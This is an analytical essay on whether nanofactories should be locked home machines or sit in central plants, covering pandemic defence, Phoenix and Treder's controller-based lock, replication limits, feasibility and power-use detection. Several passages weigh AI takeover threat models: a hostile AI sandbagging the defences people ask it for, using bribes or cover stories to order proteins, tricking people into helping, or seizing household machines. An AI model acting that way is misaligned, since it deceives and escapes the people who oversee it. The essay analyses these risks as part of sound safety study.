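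He suggests that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate notice of infection by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He puts the overall reduction at perhaps 10 to 20 times and thinks this would stop even measles. That is slightly optimistic, because a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. A tenfold reduction would leave 1.2 to 1.8, so the outbreak would still grow. An 18-fold reduction would bring the number to 1 or below.

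If each case of a disease would otherwise cause three more, about 71% of encounters would need the full 18-fold protection to stop the outbreak from growing. For a disease as contagious as measles, with 15 new infections per case, about 99% would need it. Cheap home production could help reach that coverage, but so could central plants that shipped filters years before an attack.

Local production has a clearer advantage when the threat is new or transport has failed. Consider an outbreak that starts with 100 cases and doubles every three days, and assume that home machines could make a countermeasure as soon as the design was ready, while central plants would need five more days to deliver it:

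| Time to design and approve the countermeasure | Cases when homes can make it | Cases when deliveries arrive |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 days | about 160 | about 500 |
| 60 days | about 105 million | about 333 million |

Home production cuts cases by about two-thirds in both rows, but the time needed for design and approval makes a far greater difference. Researchers designed a Covid vaccine within days, yet trials took most of a year, and no home machine would have shortened them. Buterin allows for this delay in a fictional pandemic set in 2042, in which instructions for making a vaccine take weeks to arrive and people rely mainly on existing ventilation and filters in the meantime.

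The machines also need feedstock and electricity. If lorries stop running, feedstock deliveries stop, and an attack that cuts the electricity would leave most nanofactories idle. Unless households had stocks of feedstock and their own power, local production would fail in the emergency they wanted it for.

Not every household would need a machine. If a face mask weighs 10 grams, Phoenix's nanofactory could make 400 of them in one 4 kg cycle, enough for a street. A machine in a pharmacy or clinic could provide much of the same protection under closer supervision. In Buterin's fictional pandemic, medical facilities also house the equipment that makes the vaccine. The case for local production is therefore stronger than the case for home production.

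Some attacks may have no cheap defence. Buterin accepts that his arguments about pandemics don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things). He thinks neither could give an attacker a sudden, complete victory and that it is easier to see how to defend against them, but he doesn't describe those defences in detail. An explosion would be over before anyone could download a design for a defence.

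### Whether any one site would be decisive

Central plants are obvious targets. If one plant makes all of a country's medicines, a bomb or fire there could stop the supply, whereas losing one of 100 million home nanofactories would barely reduce it. Several plants with spare capacity would remove much of this risk, so it is as much a reason to build more plants as to adopt home nanofactories.

Capture is harder to guard against. An intruder who takes over the only plant gains its full capacity and stops everyone else from using it. With home machines, an intruder would not have that monopoly as long as other owners could keep using theirs. But if all the machines took instructions from one company's server, an intruder could gain the same monopoly by taking over that server.

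The same condition limits Buterin's argument. His defences work only if the hostile AI does not control all the local authorities in charge of physical security, cannot disable every country's or city's defences at once, and does not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare. A million home nanofactories that no single party could control might help meet the first two conditions but would do little to meet the third.

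### When the defenders depend on the same AI

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that it is dangerous to build up a single dominant AI and hope it stays friendly. But he expects power to be too concentrated by the time these defences matter. If the most capable AI systems are all hostile, people who want protection will be asking their attackers to design it. Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion, adds that the hostile systems could fail to produce any defence that threatened their plans, or produce a poor version of it.

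Reliance on the dominant AI for designs is a serious problem for home production. A household with a nanofactory can make a filter in an afternoon, but it gains little independence if that AI designed the filter. Tom Davidson suggests that human experts could list promising defences themselves and become suspicious if the AI had left out the best ones. Kokotajlo doubts that enough people would agree on what an omission meant. Hundreds of people with different AI systems might be better at spotting an omission, but only if some of those systems were both capable and trustworthy.

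Societies might also fail to prepare in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, points out in the same discussion that societies rarely build defences in advance, and that even Covid did not bring massive investment in them. Kokotajlo adds that some threats are easier to handle by stopping the attacker than by protecting every possible victim, just as police look for murderers rather than expecting everyone to wear body armour.

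Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagree about how far a defender can safely lag behind an attacker. Kokotajlo fears that friendly AI systems six months behind a hostile one would lose. Davidson thinks six months might not matter, because building large-scale physical infrastructure and taking over the world would each take years. Home nanofactories would weaken Davidson's reply, because the infrastructure would already be in people's houses, available to whichever side could use it first.

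## The case for home machines that build only approved designs

The owner of an unrestricted nanofactory could make weapons in private, and so could whoever controlled a plant full of such machines. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) proposed giving households a "personal nanofactory", about the size of a microwave oven, that would make goods only from designs approved by a central authority.

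Phoenix and Treder were answering a study by the law professor Glenn Reynolds, which placed policies on a single scale from abandoning the technology to leaving it unregulated. They thought this combined two separate questions: who may have the machines, and what the machines may make. A government could let many people have nanofactories and still strictly limit what they make. Most of the products can't manufacture anything, so rules like those for cars, knives and nail guns would cover many of them, but the nanofactories themselves needed much stricter rules.

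### How the lock would work

The simplest restriction is a short list of safe designs stored in the machine, with no way to add more. Phoenix and Treder considered this fairly reliable but not very useful, and worried that somebody might take the machine apart and rewrite the list. They preferred to keep the designs in a central library and connect every machine to a central controller.

The machine must get the controller's permission before it makes any product, such as a bicycle. The controller can set conditions for particular designs. For example, it might allow medical tools only at a doctor's request, or let only the inventor make an unfinished design.

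If the controller agrees, the machine receives the design file with a cryptographic signature, a code that the library computes from the file using a secret key. The machine can check that the code matches the file but can't produce such a code itself. If anyone changes the file, the check fails and the machine won't build the design. An attacker who got a weapon design from the internet or an AI system would need the secret key or a way to make the machine skip the check.

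A machine that checked only a design's signature would still accept the design after the library had withdrawn it. If each machine had to ask the controller for permission before every build, the controller could refuse withdrawn designs and record what was built.

Phoenix and Treder wanted the machine to report its status to the controller over a physical connection that would also reveal its location. If somebody tried to open the machine, it would report the attempt immediately, and they expected the police to arrest anyone whose attempt failed. If engineers later found a flaw in one model, the controller could remotely switch off every machine of that model.

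They also suggested that a machine that lost its connection could disable itself permanently. A storm that cut a town's cables would then disable every nanofactory there for good, just when people might need water filters or medical supplies, and an attacker could cut the cables on purpose. A machine that restarted once the connection returned would be more practical, but it would give a thief time to work on it undisturbed.

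### Inventing with sealed blocks

Phoenix and Treder wanted owners, and even children, to be able to invent things, so they proposed to let people combine ready-made blocks but not change what was inside them. Each block would be a cube about 1,000 atoms on a side, or about a billion atoms. In diamond, it would be roughly 180 nanometres across, several times smaller than a bacterium and close in size to the starting blocks in Phoenix's nanofactory design. One block could hold a motor or a computer. A finished product would contain so many blocks that inventors would still have great freedom.

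Designers could not invent a new kind of nanofactory, because its fabricators have to position individual molecules and the blocks are far too big for that. The blocks are also too big to take part in biochemical reactions. But their size isn't enough to make the rule work, because one block has room for hundreds of machines the size of a ribosome, which is about 25 nanometres across. Phoenix and Treder therefore add that no block may contain machinery for building with molecules. Somebody has to check the contents of every type of block before designers can use it.

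Software could approve many designs automatically by checking each product's mechanical soundness and how much energy and computing power it would contain. More powerful products would require an engineering certificate. Any design for a product that could manipulate chemicals or individual molecules would need close supervision even while the designer was working on it. Finished designs would go into a worldwide catalogue, with tags showing where people could legally make them.

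### Why a locked machine could copy itself

Phoenix and Treder would let household machines copy themselves, because a faithful copy has the same lock. The nanofactory would be one more approved design in the library. If each machine took a day to make another, one machine could become more than 100 million in 27 days, given enough feedstock. Each copy would need permission, so the controller would always have a complete list of the machines.

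A nanofactory's design file has to describe fabricators, which the block rule keeps away from ordinary designers. Letting home machines build nanofactories would mean sending the library's most dangerous file into people's homes, where encryption would protect it only until the machine decoded it. Making all nanofactories in a few plants would avoid this, but they would spread more slowly.

A ban on self-copying might miss the machines that matter most. The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* compares two nanofactories that can make the same range of products. One takes in acetylene, a simple gas, and does all the chemistry itself, while the other only assembles finished blocks supplied in cassettes.

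The block-fed machine could copy itself fairly easily, as long as somebody kept supplying blocks. The acetylene machine could not copy itself, and might need 100 times as much mechanism to make all its own parts. A government trying to acquire the full technology would still learn and gain far more from the acetylene machine, which can also make the block-fed one. A law against self-copying machines would therefore ban the block-fed machine, which is the less dangerous of the two.

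The comparison also suggests a physical safeguard. If home machines could only assemble ready-made blocks, the chemistry would stay in the plants that made the blocks. Owners could still assemble weapons if the right blocks were on sale.

### Why a factory machine would not run wild

A lock against misuse would not be enough if the machines could escape by accident. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which Drexler wrote with Phoenix and summarised in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004), argues that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines and would be simpler and more efficient without them. A factory built this way can't spread out of control, because it stays in place and needs special feedstock.

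Merkle and Freitas added a different protection by leaving the instructions out of the machine. In their broadcast architecture, a central computer sends instructions to many simple constructors, which carry them out as they arrive. The constructors store no plans, so construction stops if the computer stops sending. Merkle called them "gutless wonders", barely able to follow an instruction such as moving an arm one nanometre to the left. Freitas and Merkle compare the architecture to a living cell, in which the nucleus sends genetic instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes.

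Freitas and Merkle would also make the constructors dependent on "vitamins", meaning ingredients that don't occur in nature. Both men helped draft the Foresight Guidelines of 1999–2000, which recommended similar protections, including audit trails, built-in expiry dates, and encryption that would scramble a machine's plans if it made any error in copying them. They accept that local control makes a system more robust and adaptable, but think central control is probably safer.

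Sitaker (2016), in *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, points out that a desktop nanofactory is already a kind of broadcast machine, because its smallest manipulators follow a program they can't access. This protects people from stray fabricators, but not from the owner if the computer that sends the instructions is inside the same machine.

Restricting what owners can build would require the machine's instructions to come from outside the house. At 100 megabits per second, Phoenix's 100-gigabyte nanofactory file would take a little over two hours to download, so a controller could send it in pieces during the nine to twelve hours of construction. Someone who had broken into the machine could still record the pieces, since storage is cheap.

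Sitaker also suggests requiring a person to complete each new machine, perhaps by installing a fuse. An AI system that had taken over the controls would then need human help with every copy, although it might trick people into helping or pay them to do so.

### What the controller could detect and stop

If everything worked, a locked machine in someone's house would be under almost as much supervision as one in a central plant. The controller would learn of a suspicious request before production began, instead of at the next inspection, and could start containment with a remote command, without searching for the house. Phoenix and Treder concluded that machines limited to approved products could go into homes "without introducing any special risks".

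The alarm would greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose each try has a 5% chance of defeating the lock. With no alarm, an attacker who made 50 tries would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. If 90% of failures led to an arrest, the overall chance would be at most about 5.5%, however many tries the attacker planned. Even a perfect alarm would leave a 5% chance, because the first try might succeed.

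A locked home machine would still have fewer checks than a central plant. In the earlier example, three imperfect checks on a plant's customers together stopped 99% of attempts. To match that, a home machine's lock and alarm would have to stop 99% by themselves.

### When one lock fails

Phoenix and Treder acknowledge that anyone who managed to build unapproved products could make an unlocked nanofactory and distribute copies of it. But they argue that technology already in use in 2003, such as the cryptography in smart cards and digital phones, could make the controls "virtually unbreakable". They add that arresting people and switching off machines remotely would deal with failed attempts and newly discovered flaws.

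This reply is much weaker after a breach. An attacker who had defeated the lock could build new machines without an alarm or remote switch, so the controller could neither locate them nor turn them off. The damage would then depend on how fast these machines spread.

Many more people would try to break the lock than would want to commit mass murder. Some would want free designs, and others would enjoy the challenge. If one owner in a million tampered with a machine each year, 100 million households would produce 100 attempts. To keep the yearly chance of a breach near 1%, the lock and alarm would have to stop 99.99% of those attempts. Most who succeeded might have no interest in weapons, but one of them could publish the method. The locks on today's 3D printers and DNA synthesizers offer some evidence of whether such a standard is realistic.

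### Weapons from approved parts

The block rule stops people from inventing new fabricators, but many weapons can be built without a new fabricator. Someone could combine approved motors, computers and batteries into a drone that attacks people. Phoenix and Treder would rely on the automatic checks of each complete design, with human reviewers for the riskier ones. They also point out that societies already know how to live with products that are dangerous by design.

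These checks might catch a weapon submitted as a single product. They would be less useful if an owner made several harmless products and joined them by hand. A catalogue of only 1,000 products contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, far too many for people to review. Software could search for the worst combinations, but an attacker could use an AI system to look for one the software had missed.

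Phoenix and Treder would let owners make as many copies of an approved product as they liked, but a product that is harmless on its own, such as a toy aircraft, could be dangerous if someone made 10,000 of them. The controller could limit quantities and search each household's production record for suspicious combinations. This would require a detailed record of what everybody made at home. Many people would find that hard to accept, even though it is milder than the surveillance Bostrom has in mind.

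### Who approves the designs

Phoenix and Treder were more confident about the lock than about the approval process, which depends partly on human institutions. They had in mind something like the US Food and Drug Administration, or Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety. Automatic checks would let officials concentrate on the few risky designs.

Such bodies make mistakes, and millions of households could build a wrongly approved product on the day it entered the catalogue. The controller could withdraw the design within minutes, much faster than a manufacturer can recall a car, but it couldn't take back what people had already built.

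A captured approval body would be worse. Whoever ran it would have much the same power as someone who had captured the central plants, except that households could unplug their machines or stop supplying feedstock if they noticed the takeover.

In *The Need For Limits*, Phoenix (2006) later acknowledged that plans for managing molecular manufacturing, including those of his own organisation, usually assume that a larger system such as the rule of law will support them. That assumption could fail if the technology made its users powerful enough to write their own law. Phoenix considered several possible limits on such power, including an AI government and his own proposal for a government of people who had agreed to have their biochemistry changed to restrain some of their impulses, but he thought all of them had problems. Openness and accountability might help, but he wasn't sure that leaders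 would still listen to the public once automated production needed almost no workers. He suggested that the biggest problem might be keeping a system with near-absolute power from becoming corrupt.

Phoenix also changed his mind about who should develop the technology. According to *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), notes published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, he now thought a public community of hobbyists and academics would be safer than a secret government project. He expected progress to be more gradual and one country to be less likely to gain a dangerous lead.

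He was discussing development, not household locks, but his idea is hard to combine with the 2003 proposal. That proposal works best if a single group builds the first nanofactory and can lock every machine descended from it. A public community would spread the knowledge needed to build one without a lock.

### Why strict limits could backfire

A lock that blocked too much would encourage people to look for an unlocked machine. Reynolds makes this point about regulation in general under the heading "Overregulation Produces Underregulation". Phoenix and Treder expected that withholding nanofactories would create pent-up demand and an uncontrollable black market. They thought a second, independent development project would be far easier and far more dangerous than the first, so they wanted the first nanofactory to be widely used, leaving fewer people with a motive to develop another. The Center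 for Responsible Nanotechnology likewise argued against a worldwide shutdown of research because it expected a shutdown to drive the work underground.

Nobody can test this prediction until nanofactories exist. But a black market in unlocked nanofactories could be harder to suppress than one in guns, because a buyer could use one machine to make more and sell them.

The argument favours a lock that allows a wide range of designs over a ban. It also counts against part of Phoenix and Treder's own plan, in which the controller would collect payment for commercial designs and enforce local laws as well as block weapons. Each extra restriction would give more people an ordinary reason to break the lock. The Foresight Institute's *molecular manufacturing step by step*, which presents the Center's views in 2005, says that weapons, vice and intellectual property violations would be difficult to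 regulate, and that clumsy attempts could create an intractable black market.

If a lock that blocked only weapons and fabricators reduced tampering from 100 attempts a year to ten, it could keep the yearly chance of a breach near 1% by defeating 99.9% of attempts instead of 99.99%. Companies that sold designs would need another way to make people pay, and they would probably press governments to let them use the lock for that purpose.

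## The case that the location of the machines matters little

The arguments for and against home production rest on the assumptions that nanofactories will exist, that households will own them, and that an attacker's chances depend on where the machines are. Sceptics have questioned each assumption. Some expect large plants to stay cheaper, so home machines never become common. Others think nobody will build a nanofactory for a century or more, if ever. Some people who worry about superhuman AI expect such a system to get what it needs from whatever production exists, or to build its own.

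### Whether large plants would stay cheaper

In the 1970s, many people expected everyone to share a few huge computers, because large machines did calculations more cheaply. They overlooked the trouble of administering a shared machine, and customers bought personal computers to avoid it. In *Whither Manufacturing?* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson thinks people have since generalized too far from this one case, and he sees no general law that production becomes more local.

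The output of a bulk-materials plant grows roughly with its volume, while the cost of its machinery grows with its surface area. A plant with 1,000 times the output therefore costs about 100 times as much (1,000^(2/3)), so each kilogram costs a tenth as much to make. Local plants save on transport, deliver faster and can offer more variety. Some enthusiasts thought transport would decide where goods were made, because making almost anything locally would cost less than shipping it. Hanson (1996), in *Re: The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, replied that this was not self-evident, and that producers also have to pay for inventing products, retooling and marketing.

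A nanofactory might not follow the rule for bulk materials. Most of Phoenix's design consists of tiny fabricators that all do the same job, so a plant with 1,000 times the output would need 1,000 times as many of them. A large plant could still save on cooling, repairs and purifying the feedstock, but its advantage might be much smaller than tenfold.

Hanson's *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* lists what would have to happen before home production became normal. The mildest scenario requires only that people can put some atoms where they want them. In the next, general-purpose plants displace specialised ones, even though specialised plants use less time, energy and material. For production to move into homes, the plants must also be small and so well automated that they rarely need people to diagnose or repair faults. In the fourth scenario, home plants become so cheap that they usually sit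 idle, and in the fifth, they can also copy themselves in much less than a year.

Each scenario adds an assumption to the one before, so each is less likely. If each added assumption had a 50% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the most radical scenario would have about a 6% chance, even if atomic precision were certain. That may be too low, because Hanson thinks self-copying is one possible route to cheap home plants, and perhaps a fast one. He also points out that a "general" plant might make most consumer goods or just most kinds of mattresses, and a mattress plant would be of little use to an attacker.

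Michael Anissimov, who wrote the blog Accelerating Future, expected home nanofactories to spread quickly. The Foresight Institute's *The first nanofactories* quotes his prediction that the first model would have many limitations, including inflexible chemistry and perhaps heavy electricity use, but might still become one of the most widely distributed. He expected "a near-exponential flood of nanofactories and nanoproducts" unless serious restrictions prevented self-copying. The Foresight Institute has also suggested that, with the right laws, the first nanofactory could quickly lead to one in every home on the planet.

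J. Storrs Hall, who replied to Anissimov for the institute, thought the first nanofactories would resemble ENIAC, an early computer that very few people could use. Skilled scientists would need thousands of steps to get one nanofactory to build another, and it would probably break down before they finished. In *limited expensive nanofactories*, Hall adds that 3D printers have improved smoothly, so he sees no reason to expect a sudden jump. He thinks even an advanced nanofactory would be nearly useless without years of software development, although he expects AI to speed up that work.

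Anissimov seems to mean a finished desktop product, while Hall means the laboratory prototypes that would come before it. Both could be right. There might be decades of unreliable prototypes, then a rapid spread once a typical machine could make more than one copy of itself before wearing out.

Even if Hanson is right about costs, people might own nanofactories without using them for most of what they buy, just as people with printers still buy books. Suppose only 1% of 100 million households owned an unlocked machine. The earlier illustrative rate of one attempt a year per 100 million owners would then mean about one attempt a century. But if people planning mass harm were 100 times as likely as everyone else to buy a machine, the rate would return to about one a year. Hanson notes that smaller plants can avoid regulation more easily, which would make them attractive to these buyers.

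If home machines stayed rare, central plants would make most goods, and somebody might still capture those plants. In *[SEQ RERUN] Whither Manufacturing?*, a later discussion of Hanson's post, one commenter imagines an arrangement in between, with a plant or two in every small city but none in people's garages, because of licensing fees and regulations. Capturing one of these plants would give an intruder only a small share of a country's production. Home production wouldn't necessarily spread power any further, since Hanson expects any company that owned the technical standards for home plants to hold a commanding position, as Intel and Microsoft did with personal computers.

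### Whether anyone can build a nanofactory

Open Philanthropy summarises two official reviews that considered the question briefly. The US National Academies devoted four pages to it in a 2006 report that Congress had requested. The committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not consider them a reliable guide to what future machines could do. It thought nobody could yet predict which reactions such machines could carry out, or their speed, error rate and energy efficiency. It recommended funding experiments that could connect the theory to demonstrations.

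The Royal Society was more dismissive in 2004, writing that it had "seen no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed work. Its report discussed the idea in only two pages, which Open Philanthropy thought seemed to address Drexler's 1986 vision of tiny mobile assemblers. The criticism therefore might not apply to a factory with fixed machinery. Drexler also says his critics misunderstand him. He does not claim that one machine could make every possible object, and he calls the idea of literally building "atom by atom" technically inaccurate.

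Drexler's best-known critic was the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley, who debated him in a chemistry magazine in 2003. The physicist Philip Moriarty is also a sceptic, but IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes him as saying that Smalley misunderstood key aspects of the process and raised flawed objections to its chemistry. Moriarty thinks molecular manufacturing would work with only a limited range of materials. It is unclear how far Drexler would disagree, since he too discusses only a limited range.

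Richard Jones, another physicist, objects to Drexler's route to a nanofactory, which would use soft machines made of biological molecules, working in liquid, to develop hard, dry machinery. Jones finds it completely unclear how anyone would make that transition, although he can't rule it out. According to a commenter on the forum essay *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, the main reason in Jones's book *Soft Machines* is that heat constantly jostles molecules, so letting parts assemble themselves, as cells do, makes more sense at that scale than moving them with rigid machinery.

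Drexler blames the slow progress on the lack of agreement about whether and how the technology could work. Jones thinks the main reason is that the science is hard. A serious attempt to build the early stages would be the best way to find out who is right. Jones estimated in 2014 that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field.

### What laboratories can do

Some of that money may already have arrived. Ben Snodin, in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022), guessed that work fairly well targeted at advanced nanotechnology was receiving $10–100 million a year. Most of it went to the companies Zyvex and Canadian Bank Note. According to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, in 2017 Canadian Bank Note acquired Nanofactory Corporation, which had employed two of the most prominent supporters of diamond-like nanotechnology. Zyvex and Canadian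 Bank Note both use microscopes that can move individual atoms. Snodin did not think this was the most promising approach, and saw little improvement since IBM first demonstrated it in 1989.

The carbon chains that Cowie and colleagues built in 2026 are a real advance, but they are tiny and cannot build anything themselves.

Chemists can make far more copies with DNA origami, in which strands of DNA fold into a designed shape by pairing with one another. Shvydun and colleagues describe boxes, gears and rotors made this way, and say that one small batch can contain about a trillion copies. A typical flat structure has about 200 points where chemists can attach other molecules, spread over 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres, so the points are about 6 or 7 nanometres (dozens of atoms) apart. If each structure starts from a strand of about 7,000 DNA letters, a trillion copies would weigh less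 than a hundredth of a milligram.

Snodin wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet used a protein structure to hold molecules in position for assembly, which might be the first step on Drexler's route. He guessed that in 35 years researchers had covered about 10% of the distance to atomically precise manufacturing. At that rate, the rest would take 315 years.

### When a nanofactory might arrive

Snodin expects progress to speed up. He gives a 20–70% chance that advanced nanotechnology, which includes nanofactories and anything else with similar manufacturing power, is possible. If it is, his median arrival date is about 2110. He also cites a 2013 guess by Hanson of roughly 100 to 300 years. But Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that a dangerous form of the technology might take less than a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed.

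Snodin puts the chance that nanotechnology arrives by 2040 at 4–5%, and most of that depends on AI. He estimates a 16% chance of transformative AI by then, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He multiplies this by a 50% chance that the technology is possible and a 40% chance that it would follow the AI before 2040, which gives about 3%. The other 1–2% is for nanotechnology arriving without transformative AI. He calls these numbers "very made up" and invites readers to substitute their own. A reader who gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2040 would get 10% instead of 3%, and one who gave it 80% would get 16%.

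If nanofactories are impossible, nobody needs to choose between putting them in homes and keeping them in industrial plants, although 3D printers and DNA synthesizers would still raise a smaller version of the question. Even limited nanofactories could be dangerous. Hall thought the first ones might be able to make only DNA, RNA and protein. A household machine like that would not help anyone build drones, but it might be very useful to someone making a pathogen.

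If the technology is possible but distant, governments can put off most decisions about where to allow it. The experts Open Philanthropy consulted thought a sudden increase in dangerous capabilities would be extremely unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless a secret project developed the technology. Snodin also expects many years of obvious development, and thinks informed people might notice even a secret project if the relevant academics stopped publishing. But he warns that AI could speed up the research, so governments may not get a long warning even if the technology seems distant now.

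### Whether a superhuman AI would need home machines

In the comments on *Whither Manufacturing?*, Hanson told Eliezer Yudkowsky that less local manufacturing would make it harder for a hostile AI to build equipment undetected. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with better-than-human social skills could use bribes or cover stories. Most laboratories already ordered proteins from outside suppliers, and he thought a smart AI could do the same without raising an alarm. A few such orders might be enough, since ribosomes are fairly general molecular factories and can copy themselves. Hanson objected that this assumed extreme intelligence, because a week-old AI system that had only ordered some proteins would have to turn them into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world.

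*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that the conclusion does not depend on any one technology. Nanoscale machines have so many possible designs that proving them all impossible would be very difficult. Even if they are all impossible, the essay argues, an AI might engineer organisms that build large machines. A gram of DNA can store about 215 petabytes, so the 100-gigabyte plans for Phoenix's nanofactory would fit into less than a millionth of a gram. The essay notes that humans are already such organisms, but people have to learn how to build a power station, and no known organism does it from instructions stored in its DNA. The essay's final alternative is ordinary robots in factories that can make more robots and factories.

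Sceptics who attack one of these routes therefore leave the others open. *Grey goo is unlikely* argues that microscopic replicators made of rare materials would struggle to find enough of those materials, much as a shortage of iron often limits algae growth. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a physicist who writes as titotal, examines Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI kills everyone with microscopic machines built from diamond-like material. titotal says the piece tests only that method and does not debunk AI risk as a whole. Yudkowsky may no longer rely on such machines. One commenter on the Drexler essay was pleased that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, had dropped exotic nanotechnology as a primary threat.

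The robot factories are the most plausible route, but also the slowest. The essay takes its estimate of a five-week doubling time from Carl Feynman, whose *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* proposes an automated workshop that could copy itself. A million-fold expansion takes 20 doublings, which at that rate would be just under two years. Another commenter guesses that a machine shop would need about five years to copy itself, even without making its own electronics and some other difficult parts. If each doubling took that long, the same expansion would take a century.

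Robot factories would also be hard to hide. A different commenter argues that an AI needing mines, factories and ships would first have to win people's trust by promising governments and investors enormous benefits. If the AI were only slightly more capable than people, they might get two or three chances to correct it.

Home nanofactories could matter most with a system like this. If 100 million household machines matched the output of Phoenix's design, they could make 400,000 tonnes of products every three hours, as long as their owners kept supplying feedstock. An AI that took control of them would not need to spend two years building factories in public. Central plants with the same capacity would be just as useful to it, but people could cut the power to a few large sites more easily than to every street.

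The argument from superhuman AI is therefore strongest for systems so capable that neither two years of visible construction nor a few guarded plants would hold them back. Even someone who is 90% confident that a hostile AI would be that capable has reason to care about location because of the other 10%. Location would also matter for misuse by people with weaker AI, who might be able to design a weapon but could not build an industry from a few mail-order proteins.

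Snodin's figures suggest that nanofactories and weak AI may not coexist for long, if at all. About two-thirds of the probability he gives to advanced nanotechnology by 2040 comes from scenarios in which transformative AI arrives first. That AI might not need household machines to cause a catastrophe, but it would not necessarily be hostile or beyond human control. If people still controlled it, misuse could be the more immediate danger, and an attacker with a home nanofactory might have extremely capable AI to help with design.

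## Whether power use and heat would reveal a home nanofactory

An attacker with an unlocked nanofactory at home could avoid order desks, co-workers and shipments, but the machine would still need electricity, nearly all of which would end up as heat. If it used enough power, the electricity company might notice the usage on the meter, or police might detect the heat from outside the house.

### How much power a home machine would need

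For each atom in a product, Phoenix allows about 4,000 zeptojoules (1 zeptojoule is 10⁻²¹ joules) for friction, 1,000 for chemistry and perhaps 1,000 for computing. He rounds the total up to 10,000 to be cautious. A kilogram of diamond contains roughly 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so making it would take 5 × 10⁸ joules, or about 140 kilowatt-hours (kWh).

A 4 kg product would therefore need 560 kWh. This is a steady 187 kW over Phoenix's three-hour cycle, which he rounds to 200 kW. Removing the heat would take almost 2 litres per second of a coolant filled with tiny capsules of ice.

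No ordinary house can draw that much power. Media Awareness Project's *Hydro Records Show Drop In Grow Ops*, a copy of a news story from British Columbia, gives 93 kWh a day as three times the average for a home there. The average home therefore used about 31 kWh a day, or 1.3 kW, and Phoenix's machine would draw as much power as 145 such homes. A 200-amp, 240-volt connection, common in American houses, can carry at most 48 kW, and the machine could use all of that only if everything else in the house were switched off.

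At 48 kW, the 4 kg product would take about 12 hours instead of three. Copying the 9.4 kg machine would take about 1,316 kWh and just over 27 hours, compared with the nine to twelve hours that Phoenix's cycle time implies. Extra machines in the same house would have to share the connection, so the household could make at most about 8 kg a day. An owner who wanted to multiply machines faster would have to put some of them in other buildings.

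A patient attacker could run the machine at 2 kW, about as much as a room heater. Making a copy would then take 27 days, and an otherwise average household would use 79 kWh a day, which is high but not extraordinary.

Making many weapons would take far less energy than making a copy of the nanofactory. A 100-gram device would take 14 kWh, less than an average home uses in half a day. A single gram of a microscopic product would take about as much as boiling a full kettle. Power use depends on how much a machine makes, so an observer could learn very little from it about how dangerous the product is.

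### What a more efficient machine would use

Phoenix's estimate may be much too high for a mature design. Freitas and Merkle compare the energy that different systems need to produce a kilogram of themselves, and the range is enormous. The table applies several of these figures to a 9.4 kg machine:

| Energy use | kWh per kg | kWh per 9.4 kg copy | Equivalent use by an average home |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
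| Phoenix's design | 140 | 1,316 | 42 days |
| The bacterium *E. coli*, growing on glucose | 13 | 125 | 4 days |
| 100 times as efficient as Phoenix's design | 1.4 | 13 | 10 hours |
| Drexler's molecular mills | 0.03 | 0.26 | 12 minutes |

A machine 100 times as efficient as Phoenix's could copy itself with about as much electricity as an electric car uses to drive 40 or 50 miles. At 2 kW, it would finish overnight, and nobody could distinguish its power use from the household's ordinary use.

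Phoenix's energy budget suggests how hard that would be to achieve. Even if engineers eliminated the energy used by friction and computing, the 1,000 zeptojoules for chemistry would remain. The machine would then be only ten times as efficient as before, or about as efficient as the bacterium. To do better, it would have to recover energy that atoms release as they bond. Phoenix thinks this is possible if the machinery is stiff enough not to snap from one position to another.

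Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) proposed molecular mills, which carry molecules along a belt past stations that each repeat one chemical step. Freitas and Merkle, citing the book, say the mills would use about 100,000 joules per kilogram. They also describe Drexler's complete desktop system, which would weigh about 1 kg and could copy itself in about an hour. At the mills' rate, making a kilogram an hour would release about 28 watts of heat. Assembly, computing and pumping would add to this, but even 40 times that heat would only match a small room heater.

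Phoenix decided against mills because each station in a mill performs only one operation, and nobody had worked out how many stations a versatile nanofactory would need. A home machine that could make almost anything might therefore be less efficient than mills. Even if it were much less efficient, it would still be very hard to find from its electricity use.

Heat is a problem for the owner mainly at high power. A machine running at 48 kW would heat the house like about 30 room heaters. About 17 litres of tap water a minute, warmed by 40°C, could carry the heat away, but making each copy would use some 28,000 litres, which the water company might notice. At 2 kW, the owner could just open a window. In winter, the machine could replace an electric heater and leave the electricity bill unchanged.

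### How well the search for indoor cannabis worked

Authorities have used electricity records to look for people who grow cannabis indoors under powerful lamps. In 2006, British Columbia passed a law that let local governments obtain the records of homes with unusually high consumption. The City of Surrey's *Surrey Crime Reduction Strategy* (2007) gives the threshold as 93 kWh a day. A household making one copy of Phoenix's machine at 2 kW would have stayed below that threshold.

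Surrey's staff first removed addresses with an innocent explanation for high power use, such as electric heating or a very large house. Teams that included an electrical inspector and a firefighter then visited the others. In the first half of 2007, they found electrical faults in 86% of the 348 homes they inspected, but bad wiring does not prove that anyone was growing cannabis.

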